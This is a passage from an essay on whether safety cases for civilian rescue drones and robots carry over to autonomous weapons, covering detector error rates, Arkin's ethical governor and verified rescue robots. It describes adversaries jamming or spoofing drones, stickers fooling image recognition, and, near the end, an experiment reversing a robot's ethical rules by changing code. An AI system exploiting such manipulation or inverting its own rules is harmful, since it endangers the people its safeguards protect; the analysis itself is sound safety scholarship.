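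Assessing a weapon's safety requires someone to define what is intended. In its directive, the Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that the commander expected and the law tolerates therefore don't count as a failure of the weapon. On a literal reading, a deliberate attack on civilians isn't an unintended engagement either, because the commander meant it. The department prohibits such attacks in a separate paragraph by requiring everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law of war. A weapon could therefore have an excellent safety record by the directive's definition even if its users committed war crimes with it.

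Civilian engineers also approve machines that injure people on purpose, but their safety cases cover those people, while a weapon's safety case leaves out the people its user attacks. A radiotherapy machine, for example, destroys tissue, and its safety case treats radiation in the wrong place as the hazard. The doctor's prescription defines the right place, much as a commander's order does for a weapon. I think this comparison shows that safety engineers can handle a damaging machine if someone else defines the damage. But the patient has agreed to the treatment and stands to benefit from it, so the engineers are still protecting everyone the machine touches.

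The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) says that whether an AI system complies with policy and ethical principles "is determined by how it does it", not by what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that any given concept could be. This rule is workable for logistics software, but nobody can even write the top claim of a weapon's safety case until someone has decided whom the weapon may attack.

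### What the lawyers can settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of weapons. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense requires a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Its armed services also have to review modifications, so arming a drone that a fire service already uses would require a review that the fire service never needed.

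A favourable review still doesn't establish the army's top claim, because it shows that the weapon has lawful uses, and a particular attack might not be one of them. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both depend on what the commander knows at the time, so nobody can settle the question in a file written two years earlier.

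To avoid this problem, the army can leave the judgement to a person during the mission, in which case the safety case has to include evidence about that person's information, training and time to decide. Or it can restrict the weapon to situations where the answer hardly varies, such as shooting down missiles approaching a ship far from any civilians. Mathematical proof does not avoid the problem. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that a well-known attempt to verify an autonomous aircraft's ethical choices assumed a single context that the designers had foreseen.

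### An enemy chooses the conditions

Even a valid certificate covers only the conditions it names, which engineers call the operational design domain. The flood drone's domain includes light wind and a satellite signal, so its certificate doesn't show that the drone can fly safely in a gale.

The UK Ministry of Defence has a rule for almost exactly the army's situation. When it buys a civilian robot that contains AI, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those the military expects. They must then test how far the AI's performance drops. Anyone who reuses a trained model also needs to know the assumptions behind it and its known errors and weaknesses. This could be a serious obstacle, because a civilian manufacturer may not have recorded that information or may not want to share it.

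Some of the delta is ordinary engineering, such as more dust or a heavier load. Enemies are harder to deal with because they choose the conditions. Suppose 99% of the flood drone's flights have a good satellite signal and one in 1,000 of those fails, while the other 1% lose the signal and one in five of those fails. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. A civil regulator might accept that, because experience shows how rarely the signal disappears. An enemy with a jammer can make it disappear on every flight, and the failure rate rises to 20%, almost 70 times as high, with no change to the drone. The army can keep the two failure rates, if the fire service measured them well. It can't keep the weights.

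An enemy can also corrupt the evidence by sending false satellite signals, so that the drone may leave its area while its log shows that it stayed inside. The fire service's 35-metre margin covers errors of 5 metres, but false signals can produce an error of any size. The army would need a positioning source that doesn't depend on satellites, and new tests of how far that source drifts.

The Department of Defense considers enemy action when it approves weapons. Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, and it wants evidence that a weapon works against opponents who adapt. A substantial change in the countermeasures it expects can trigger a new senior review, just as a change of target can. But an enemy can change a jamming method much faster than three senior officials can review a weapon. The department also requires monitoring after fielding and software that engineers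 can correct quickly. This helps, although each correction then needs testing to check that it hasn't damaged a safety feature.

Jamming affects the claim about stopping the drone in a different way. The flood drone flies home when it loses its link, and the fire service has evidence that it does so reliably. An army may not want this behaviour, because an enemy could then defeat every drone by jamming it. According to CSIS, most current drones crash or drift off course once they lose their operators, which is a major reason to give them more autonomy. The Department of Defense limits that autonomy, however. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator, so it must break off if the link is down.

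Adversaries may even want a weapon to cause an accident. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that an incident involving these weapons could cause the United States to lose access to bases or airspace abroad, which gives adversaries a reason to trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Civil safety engineers rarely have to plan for someone who benefits from a failure. A fire service might face a hoaxer or a thief, but hardly anyone gains a strategic advantage if its drone hits a bystander.

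### Who signs the certificate

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as the work of an independent body. Most of the standards it reviews contain little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty, and the international committee in charge of robot standards excludes military applications. A civilian robot certificate is therefore of little help to an army.

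They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each in its own way. The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as keeping a drone level in a gust. The rules layer applies explicit regulations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't settle. For example, a flood drone losing power might have to choose between coming down on a roof with people on it and coming down in open water. It would choose the water if it followed a principle that puts human safety first.

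The layers show roughly where reuse stops for the two drones. Evidence about reactions mostly carries over, except where the extra weight or enemy action affects it. At the rules layer, the army can keep the method of checking that the software follows a rule, but it has to add rules of engagement. It also has to drop the flood drone's main principle, or at least add an exception for lawful targets, and the exception is the hard part. Applying the layers this way extends the framework, which Fisher and colleagues offer as a roadmap for regulators and researchers, not as a finished standard.

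Like DARPA, they think an assessor sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit differs from one that speeds to avoid a crash.

Weapons approval also falls short on independence. Pentagon officials approve the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, with advice from a working group of federal employees and serving military personnel. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Secrecy may make this arrangement unavoidable, but by Fisher and colleagues' definition it is closer to internal approval than to certification.

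Ghost Robotics' *Robots in the Real World* cites the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 as an example of the regulation that should govern armed robots. The company makes four-legged robots, which Japan's Self-Defense Force used to scout evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake. The directive doesn't cover these robots when they are unarmed, and it binds only the US defence department, so a foreign army that armed one would need its own rules.

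The directive may soon change. The presidential memorandum that ordered the overdue update, NSPM-11, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial or open-source AI, according to Gallego's letter. If more software is adapted, someone will have to work out the military delta more often. Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), credits the 2023 text with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and resist manipulation. Those requirements are close to the smaller claims in the army's safety case, so weakening them would directly weaken the case. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contains more continuity than change.

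### What the British military has borrowed

British military aviation has adopted some civil safety methods. Its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, complained in *MAA/RN/2024/01* (2024) that technology had advanced faster than the standards needed to certify AI in safety-critical aircraft systems. The following October it issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which points applicants to several civilian sources, including York's AMLAS and guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency. For military drones that don't need full certification, the authority also accepts SORA as a valid way to assess the risk to life.

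The authority's technical advice would suit the fire service just as well. It recommends that early users of machine learning train a model on large, high-quality datasets and then freeze it, because nobody yet knows how to assure software that keeps adapting in flight. It also suggests surrounding the model with conventional software that limits what the aircraft can do. It considers testing every foreseeable condition infeasible, so it advises developers to expect some anomalous behaviour and design for it, for example with manual overrides and kill switches.

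However, the notice concerns AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority accepts SORA for assessing the risk to "2nd and 3rd Party" life, which roughly means other defence personnel and the public, and doesn't seem meant to include the people a weapon's user is trying to hit. In this notice, the British military has therefore borrowed civil methods to assess whether a drone will fall on someone, a-purpose they suit well, but not whether an attack drone chooses the right target.

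AMLAS could in principle go further, because its users begin with safety requirements from the wider system. An army could write "does not mark ambulances as targets" as a requirement and follow the same steps for data, training and testing. The method would help show whether the detector met that requirement, but not whether the list of requirements was complete or what error rate would be acceptable, which are the more contentious decisions for a weapon.

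Wider British policy encourages this kind of borrowing. Under JSP 936, programmes should adopt civil standards where possible and consult military ones for whatever the civil standards don't cover. A 2025 UK Ministry of Defence report describes JSP 936 as the principal framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, which made a review due around November 2026. Safety cases also remain part of how Britain buys equipment. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (September 2026) links safety case reports, where they apply, to the approval points in a system's life.

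Outsiders can examine and criticise the civil methods that Britain has borrowed, but not the guidance on the ethical questions those methods leave out. The second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, listed it in 2025 as unavailable to the general public.

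## Is finding a person to save the same problem as finding a person to attack?

When the army tried to reuse the flood drone's paperwork, the evidence about its person detector was the least useful part. A search drone and an attack drone both have to pick out a small human figure from the air, often through dust or in bad light, but the worse error is a miss for the search drone and a false identification for the attack drone. If a search drone misses someone, that person may die, while a false report wastes an hour of a crew's time. If an attack drone mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the civilian may die, and missing a fighter usually does the army much less harm.

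### When to act on a detection

Suppose a drone reports a person, and the report is correct with probability p. Acting on a wrong report costs C_false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. Ignoring a correct report costs C_miss, so the expected cost of ignoring it is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a wasted search does 1 unit of harm and missing a survivor does 99. Rescuers should then search whenever the chance of finding a survivor is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so they should check even a report that is 98% likely to be a rock. For the attack drone, if killing a civilian does 99 units of harm and missing a fighter does 1, the threshold is 99%. These numbers are made up, and anyone who thinks killing a civilian is more than 99 times as bad as missing a fighter would set the drone's threshold higher.

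Changing one setting would rarely be enough for an army to convert a rescue detector, because few detectors can get 99% of their flags right when genuine targets are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates (warm or person-shaped patches) are genuine, and the detector flags 95% of the genuine ones and 5% of the others. It would make about 9.5 correct detections and 49.5 false alarms, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

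That is good enough for a rescue team, which now has 59 places to check instead of 1,000. Using the values above, the team's errors add up to 99 units, compared with 990 if it ignored every candidate. An attacker who fired at all 59 would hit about five wrong targets for every right one and couldn't undo the harm. The attacker's errors would add up to about 4,900 units, compared with 10 for never firing.

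To make 99% of its flags correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 instead of one in 20. The attacker could also look again. If each look were independent and just as accurate, a second positive result would raise the probability to 78% and a third to 98.6%, just short of the 99% target. But repeated looks are rarely independent, because a rock that resembles a person in one look is likely to resemble one in the next. Rescuers can check more reliably by walking over to whatever the detector flagged.

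A real search in Japan had a similar imbalance. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, describe the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in April 2023. They ran two versions of a detector over 18,759 drone images. One version flagged 1,522 images and the other 1,377. Reviewers looked through all of them and sent four to the search teams. A simpler program that looks for unusual colours produced another 5,234 candidates, but the reviewers sent none of those to the teams. Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper came out. Reviewing the images took a lot of time, but it didn't hurt anyone.

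### How well drones find people

Researchers usually report *recall*, the share of people present that a detector finds, and *precision*, the share of its detections that are people. The fully trained version of Manzini and Murphy's detector had 84% recall and 79% precision on HERIDAL, a standard collection of aerial photographs for mountain rescue. In Japan it often labelled rocks, bushes and branches as people and missed members of the search team.

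Two studies from November 2026 help explain the gap. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), by two authors from Flower Mound High School, tested three common detectors under simulated smoke, dust, floodwater, darkness and other conditions on HERIDAL and on SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), funded by Numberz.ai, tested detectors on places that were not in their training data. The Venkat and Anjali rows below are for YOLO11n, a standard small detector that outperformed their own.

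| Study | Images | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | HERIDAL, clear daylight | 75–79% |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | SARD, clear daylight | 88–89% |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | Both, darkened to a dim dusk | 0% |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani | 300 real dusk and night images | 2 of 759 |
| Venkat and Anjali | HERIDAL, new locations | 45%, with 0.87 false detections per image |
| Venkat and Anjali | The same, after a second model rescored the 16 best detections | 54%, with 0.64 false detections per image |
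| Venkat and Anjali | Thermal images, new recordings | 55%, with 0.14 false detections per image |

Only one detector, trained on SARD, was tested on real night photographs. The photographs show city streets, so darkness is probably not the only reason it failed.

A rescue team can't solve the darkness problem by lowering the detector's threshold to 1%. A score that Vinaykumar and Kamasani calculated across every possible threshold also fell almost to zero in the darkest setting. Their more worrying point is that an operator who sees no detections can't tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working. They suggest using the drone to measure the light level and telling operators when not to rely on the detector, which would be cheap.

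Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false detections per image. At new locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. A rescue team could tolerate this for a while, although even 0.64 false detections per image comes to about 77 a minute at two images a second, many of them probably repeated detections of the same rock. False detections are much less tolerable in a weapon. If 99% of its detections were correct at the test range and false alarms then became 3.4 times as common, about one attack in 30 would be wrong instead of one in 100.

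Better sensors help in some settings. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone built by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber that combines many thermal images to suppress the leaves in front of a person. In 17 field experiments in forests, it found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. It flew about 35 metres up at walking pace or slower, and the people had to stay still, so it suits finding an injured hiker much better than finding a soldier on the move.

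### What the error rates leave out

The threshold rule treats the person on the ground as passive, but a survivor normally wants to be found and a combatant hides. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person from heights of 60 metres and above. When the person kept still in ordinary earth-toned clothes, they were among YOLO11n's 16 best detections in at most 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, this rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres. The clips are few, and pose and tree cover varied along with height, but the effect of the vest is large.

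A mountain rescue service can improve its detection rate by asking hikers to dress brightly, but an army's enemies wear camouflage and many civilians don't. A detector that has trouble finding people whose clothing blends in would tend to find the civilians and miss the soldiers, so civilians would make up a larger share of the people it flagged than of the people present.

The training data has a related bias. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that most public aerial datasets that label only people are for search and rescue, so they are an obvious starting point for anyone building a detector of people from the air. Manzini and Murphy complain that the people in the three main wilderness datasets often wear clean, bright clothes, stand in the open or on trails, and even hold drone controllers. Lost hikers, who tend to be muddy and sheltering, look different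 from the people in these images, and soldiers under cover differ at least as much.

The larger omission is the difference between detecting a person and identifying a lawful target. A small patch of pixels can be enough to show that a person is present. In a search image shown in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), the person occupies about 23 by 26 pixels of a frame 1,920 pixels wide. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on their status and conduct. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* explains that the law protects civilians and also fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, for example because they are wounded or have surrendered. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in a second without any change in uniform or body heat.

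People find this judgement hard too. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Australian military cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues. In one set of videos, someone came out of a cabin and produced either a rifle or a camera. The person was in plain view, so detection was easy. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a correct decision was 94% when someone in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the object was a camera. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape lowered accuracy. With darker, blurrier video, the figures fell to 87% and 20%.

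Even certainty about a person's status would not settle whether to attack. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, argues that the law of war permits force against lawful targets but doesn't require it, so the human capacity to hold back matters. In the threshold rule, C_miss for a weapon is therefore partly a choice. A commander who sees no need to kill a particular soldier can set it at zero, and then no probability short of certainty is high enough to justify an attack. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, rejects the calculation altogether and calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to target people, however accurate they are.

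### A weapon that looks for people to spare

A weapon could also use detection to hold fire. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose leaving the choice of targets to people, as now, and giving the weapon software that recognises protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If the software unexpectedly detected one of these in the target area, the weapon would abort the strike.

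Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally just" AI, or MinAI. A "maximally just" system would have to work out everything a weapon may or must do, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. Their example is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which also assumes that the robot can already tell fighters from civilians accurately. They think a short list of fixed prohibitions leaves a machine less to interpret and so fewer ways to make a fatal mistake, and that existing technology is good enough to start.

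MinAI is the part of a weapon closest to a rescue skill. A false alarm cancels a lawful strike, while a miss may kill patients in a hospital. Under the threshold rule, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the weapon should hold fire whenever the chance that something protected is present exceeds 1%, just as a rescue team should check a report that has a 1% chance of being right. The base-rate problem also applies. If 10 of 1,000 planned strikes would hit something protected, the detector from the earlier example would stop 9.5 of them and also cancel 49.5 lawful ones.

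In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues accept that trade-off, but say wrongful cancellations should be infrequent. They list the eight combinations of what is true, what the operator believes and what the machine detects. A protected object goes unprotected only when the operator and the machine both fail to recognise it. If the operator misses 10% of protected objects and the machine independently misses 20%, both miss the same object 2% of the time.

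The best argument for the proposal is the chance to correct human error. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which found that the vast majority came from human error. Attackers had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken them for combatants. In 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although it had reported its location and was on the no-strike list.

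But the operator's and machine's errors may not be independent. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured protective emblem may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and a weapon with the same kind of sensor would have the same difficulty. In *A next generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues argue that the emblem's visibility hasn't kept up with autonomous weapons, and explore markings that would work at other frequencies. Operators may also check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

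In published trials, Devitt and colleagues show a standard detector recognising red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It also recognises a white flag, a man with his hands behind his head, and two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. These pictures show that recognition is possible, but an army would need to know the detector's miss and false-alarm rates in realistic conditions.

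Some military software already displays similar information to soldiers. Riotact (2023) described a system that flags protected symbols and can detect whether people have their hands raised. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* reports that Australian controllers have used another vision system, Athena AI, during fast-changing targeting. But labels may not be enough. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 54 cadets in one round and 27 in another, and found that whether labels were correct, incorrect or missing made no significant difference to decisions. Those labels didn't concern hospitals, but the result gives some reason to prefer Galliott and Scholz's version, in which the weapon itself stops.

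Critics worry that fighters will paint red crosses on their own vehicles. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, that armies can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that MinAI reacts only to protected objects the targeting staff did not expect. Once the staff have identified a fake hospital, its red cross won't stop the weapon from attacking. This doesn't help with a symbol painted ten minutes before the attack, which the staff wouldn't know about. It also creates a serious risk, because if the staff wrongly decide that a real hospital is fake, its red cross is no longer unexpected and the weapon will attack.

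Another objection is that small changes to an object can fool image recognition. In one experiment, stickers made a program read stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. Galliott and Scholz blame this result on unrealistic hand-cropped images, and cite a second team that found no errors when a detector first located the sign in the whole scene. They admit that this needs more research. They would also publish the code and data so that others could find weaknesses, though this would help attackers as well as defenders. Still, a trick that hides a real red cross from the weapon leaves the hospital no worse off than it is with today's weapons, provided the people involved are as careful as before.

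An enemy could also damage or blind the weapon's sensor. Galliott and Scholz say that anyone who does this in self-defence isn't behaving like a humanitarian organisation, so the weapon doesn't need to protect them. This argument seems incomplete, because the fighters who blind the sensor may be next door to a clinic. Smoke and darkness could also blind it unintentionally, and the weapon could then fail silently, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani found with search drones. Designers would have to decide whether a weapon with a blinded sensor should treat "no red cross detected" as permission to continue, or hold fire and let a smoke grenade stop it. That decision matters more than improving recall by a few points.

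MinAI's most important limit is that most civilians don't wear a protective symbol. A family in a car has no red cross and isn't surrendering, so MinAI gives them little protection. Wounded soldiers are on Galliott and Scholz's list, but from above many of them would look like the person Venkat and Anjali's detectors almost always missed, who was lying still in earth-coloured clothes.

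## Can a robot's ethical rules be moved to another robot, or reversed?

Galliott and Scholz preferred a short list of prohibitions to the fuller rules of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built it in 2009 for a simulated armed drone, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin's laboratory later rebuilt it for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease get along with their carers. This is a rare documented case of an assurance tool moving from weapons to care. Ethical rules may also be easy to reverse. In 2016 two researchers in Bristol turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of code.

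### How the governor decides

The governor is between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as largely a "bolt-on component", so designers can add it without rebuilding the rest of the robot. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

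When the drone's controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The software posts these statements on a shared "blackboard" and re-evaluates them for each proposed attack.

The governor then compares these statements with its rules, starting with the prohibitions. Each rule lists its type, its legal origin, a description in words, whether it is switched on, and a logical condition. The rule that protects cultural property has the condition "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". If any active prohibition's condition is true, the governor blocks the attack.

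If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation, which is an order in the rules of engagement that requires force. One obligation in the prototype was to attack enemy convoys. Without an obligation, the drone does not fire, even if an attack would be lawful.

In the last step, which concerns proportionality, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then looks up how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. The prototype's table, whose values the designers made up, allows no civilian harm for targets of the lowest importance and a high level for those of the highest.

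The whole procedure fits in one line. The governor permits an attack only if

T and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ) and P,

where T means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is the condition of a prohibition, each O is the condition of an obligation, and P means that the expected harm is acceptable. People set the required certainty before the mission.

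In this formula, missing evidence can either prevent an attack or allow one. If the drone can't identify its target or finds no obligation to attack, it doesn't attack. But if it overlooks a hospital, the hospital prohibition isn't triggered and the attack can go ahead. A drone whose maps and sensors together miss one hospital in five will fail to apply the rule to one hospital in five, even if its logic is sound.

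### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that searched for enemy forces along a set flight path. They programmed the drone's controller to attack any enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to stop.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported which rule had applied. In the other, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applied to attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation required it. The governor rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital and selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

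The governor worked as its designers intended both times, but the taxi case shows that much of its ethics is specific to war. A rescue service has no target whose destruction could justify a death in a taxi, so it couldn't adopt the proportionality step even with lower limits.

The demonstration also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is identifying targets. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that Arkin's team included the target information in each scenario. Arkin and colleagues admit that the accurate identification their design assumes was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to surpass people eventually because of faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points. They may be right, but a drone that can't distinguish a rock from a hiker in new terrain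 would put false statements on the blackboard.

Nallur also writes that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The prototype avoided the problem by reducing military value to a number from one to five. The two scenarios are therefore decent evidence that the software applies its rules correctly to true statements, but little evidence of how it would perform over a real city.

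### From an armed drone to a clinic

Parkinson's disease weakens control of the facial muscles, so patients may look blank whatever they feel. Carers can misread them, and the relationship suffers. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin propose a robot that watches both people and steps in when either one's dignity is threatened.

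The design was originally military. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin lists an ethical architecture "developed earlier for the military" among the project's components. Dennis and Fisher, who did not work on the project, also say the two governors have the same basic architecture.

| Part | Armed drone | Parkinson's robot |
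|---|---|---|
| Evidence module | Turns sensor data into true-or-false statements | The same |
| Typical statement | The target is near a hospital | The patient has left the seat |
| Source of the rules | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Clinical manuals and an expert's comments |
| Form of the rules | Constraints that an attack must satisfy | If-then rules that trigger a response |
| Output | Permission to fire, or none | A choice of remarks and gestures |

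Shim and Arkin left the record for each rule almost unchanged. They kept the fields for type, origin, description, activity and logical condition, and added one that specifies the response. They needed the new field because a mediator has to choose between several ways of stepping in, whereas the drone's governor had only one thing to permit.

The researchers wrote four prohibitions, against yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too quiet. They also wrote two obligations, that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone be safe. To apply the rule on yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness over the first few minutes. It responds if the patient then stays louder than that by a certain margin for a certain time. The researchers planned to set the margin and the time by experiment. The robot might turn its head to the patient and say, "Let's calm down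 now." If several rules apply at once, safety comes first. The robot also stops using a response that has just failed.

The words "prohibition" and "obligation" changed meaning between the drone and the Parkinson's robot. The drone's rules restrict the drone, but five of the six Parkinson's rules restrict the patient, and the sixth protects both the patient and the caregiver. A module that Arkin's team designed to keep a robot from doing wrong became one that corrects a human. Correcting a human needs a different justification because it can harm the patient's dignity, which the robot is there to protect, whereas a drone has no dignity to harm.

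Even within health care, the rules did not transfer well from one group of patients to another. Shim and Arkin took much of their material on angry patients from a manual about outpatient treatment for substance abuse. An occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that such instructions could be sensitive for patients with the disease. The therapist wanted responses that didn't blame the patient, more use of the patient's medical history, and priority for safety over everything else. Shim and Arkin revised the rules accordingly.

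At first, that review was the only evaluation they reported. The project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a later version on a humanoid robot and an interview study in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of it intervening. Torres (2017) reports in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* that nine older adults took part and had mixed reactions. They liked the emphasis on safety but disliked the robot's commanding tone. One said that if the robot told them to calm down, "I'd smack him." They also wanted to know whether both parties would have to consent to the robot's use.

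Nine people's opinions of a video can reveal an obvious mistake, such as the tone, but they can't show whether the robot improves anyone's care. The transfer succeeded as engineering, since the researchers reused a structure for collecting evidence and applying rules. A rescue service could probably do the same, for example with a rule that keeps a drone away from helicopters, but the service would have to write and test every rule itself.

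### Proving that a robot obeys

A rescue robot has to initiate help, which Dennis and Fisher call proactivity, so a governor that can only block actions isn't enough. The Parkinson's robot is somewhat proactive because it speaks up when a rule applies. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory went further with a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole.

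The experiment used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, as both the rescuer and the humans. The rescuer had a "consequence engine" that simulated each action it could take and predicted what would happen to everyone. In the simplest form of the scoring, a safe outcome counted as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into a hole as 10. If every action left the human equally safe, the rescuer could continue its own task. Otherwise it chose the action that was least bad for the human, even if that meant a collision. It could save a human by moving into their path, because the humans swerved to avoid obstacles. The rescuer succeeded every time when one human was in danger. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

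Trials like these can't cover every situation. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rewrote the engine so that a model checker could examine it. A model checker is a program that explores every path another program can take to find any that breaks a stated property. It needs a finite number of situations, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side, and at each step each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

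The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. But it did confirm that if the robot believes that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen.

Dennis and colleagues then used a second model checker to calculate probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second did about 72% of the time. Nobody was in danger when the robot made its first move, so it went to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. This put the hole between it and the second human. A rule that kept the robot near people who might soon need help could have saved the second human, but it had no such rule. The grid is much cruder than the laboratory, so 72% is not an estimate of how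 a real robot would perform, but the result does show that a robot can obey all its rules and still be a poor rescuer.

The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, so there were 16⁴, or 65,536, cases in total. In every case, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if all the other actions did too.

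Similar proofs confirmed the rest of the ranking, in which any harm to a human outweighs any harm to the robot. So the robot would let itself fall into the hole to avoid bumping into someone. A rescue team might reasonably prefer the bump, especially if the robot is carrying the only oxygen supply. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't yet make exceptions like this. It also looks only one action ahead and treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. The researchers assume that someone outside the system has already set the priorities, and the proofs show only that the engine follows them.

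This limitation also means the method would carry over easily to weapons, because a model checker works the same way whatever the rules require. An army could use one to prove that Arkin's governor never permits an attack while the statement "the target is near a hospital" is true. The army would need other evidence that the statement is true whenever there is a hospital nearby. If someone gave the Bristol engine a ranking that favoured falls, the checker could prove that the engine followed that ranking.

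However, the checker would detect the change if engineers ran it on the altered software with the original ranking as the standard. Proof is therefore a good defence against someone who tampers with the rules but doesn't control the checking.

### A minus sign

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) deliberately reversed a robot's rules. They imagine a robot called Walter that helps its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Walter has X-ray vision and points to the correct cup. This requires knowing where the ball is, predicting how the owner will react to a hint, and knowing that the owner would rather not lose money.

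The real experiment used two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One played the human and the other the assistant. Two marks on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and only the assistant had information on which was which. About once a second, the assistant evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

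For each action, the assistant's software predicted where both robots would end up. It assumed that the human was heading for the button closest to its direction of travel, but would change course if the assistant pointed to a button. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

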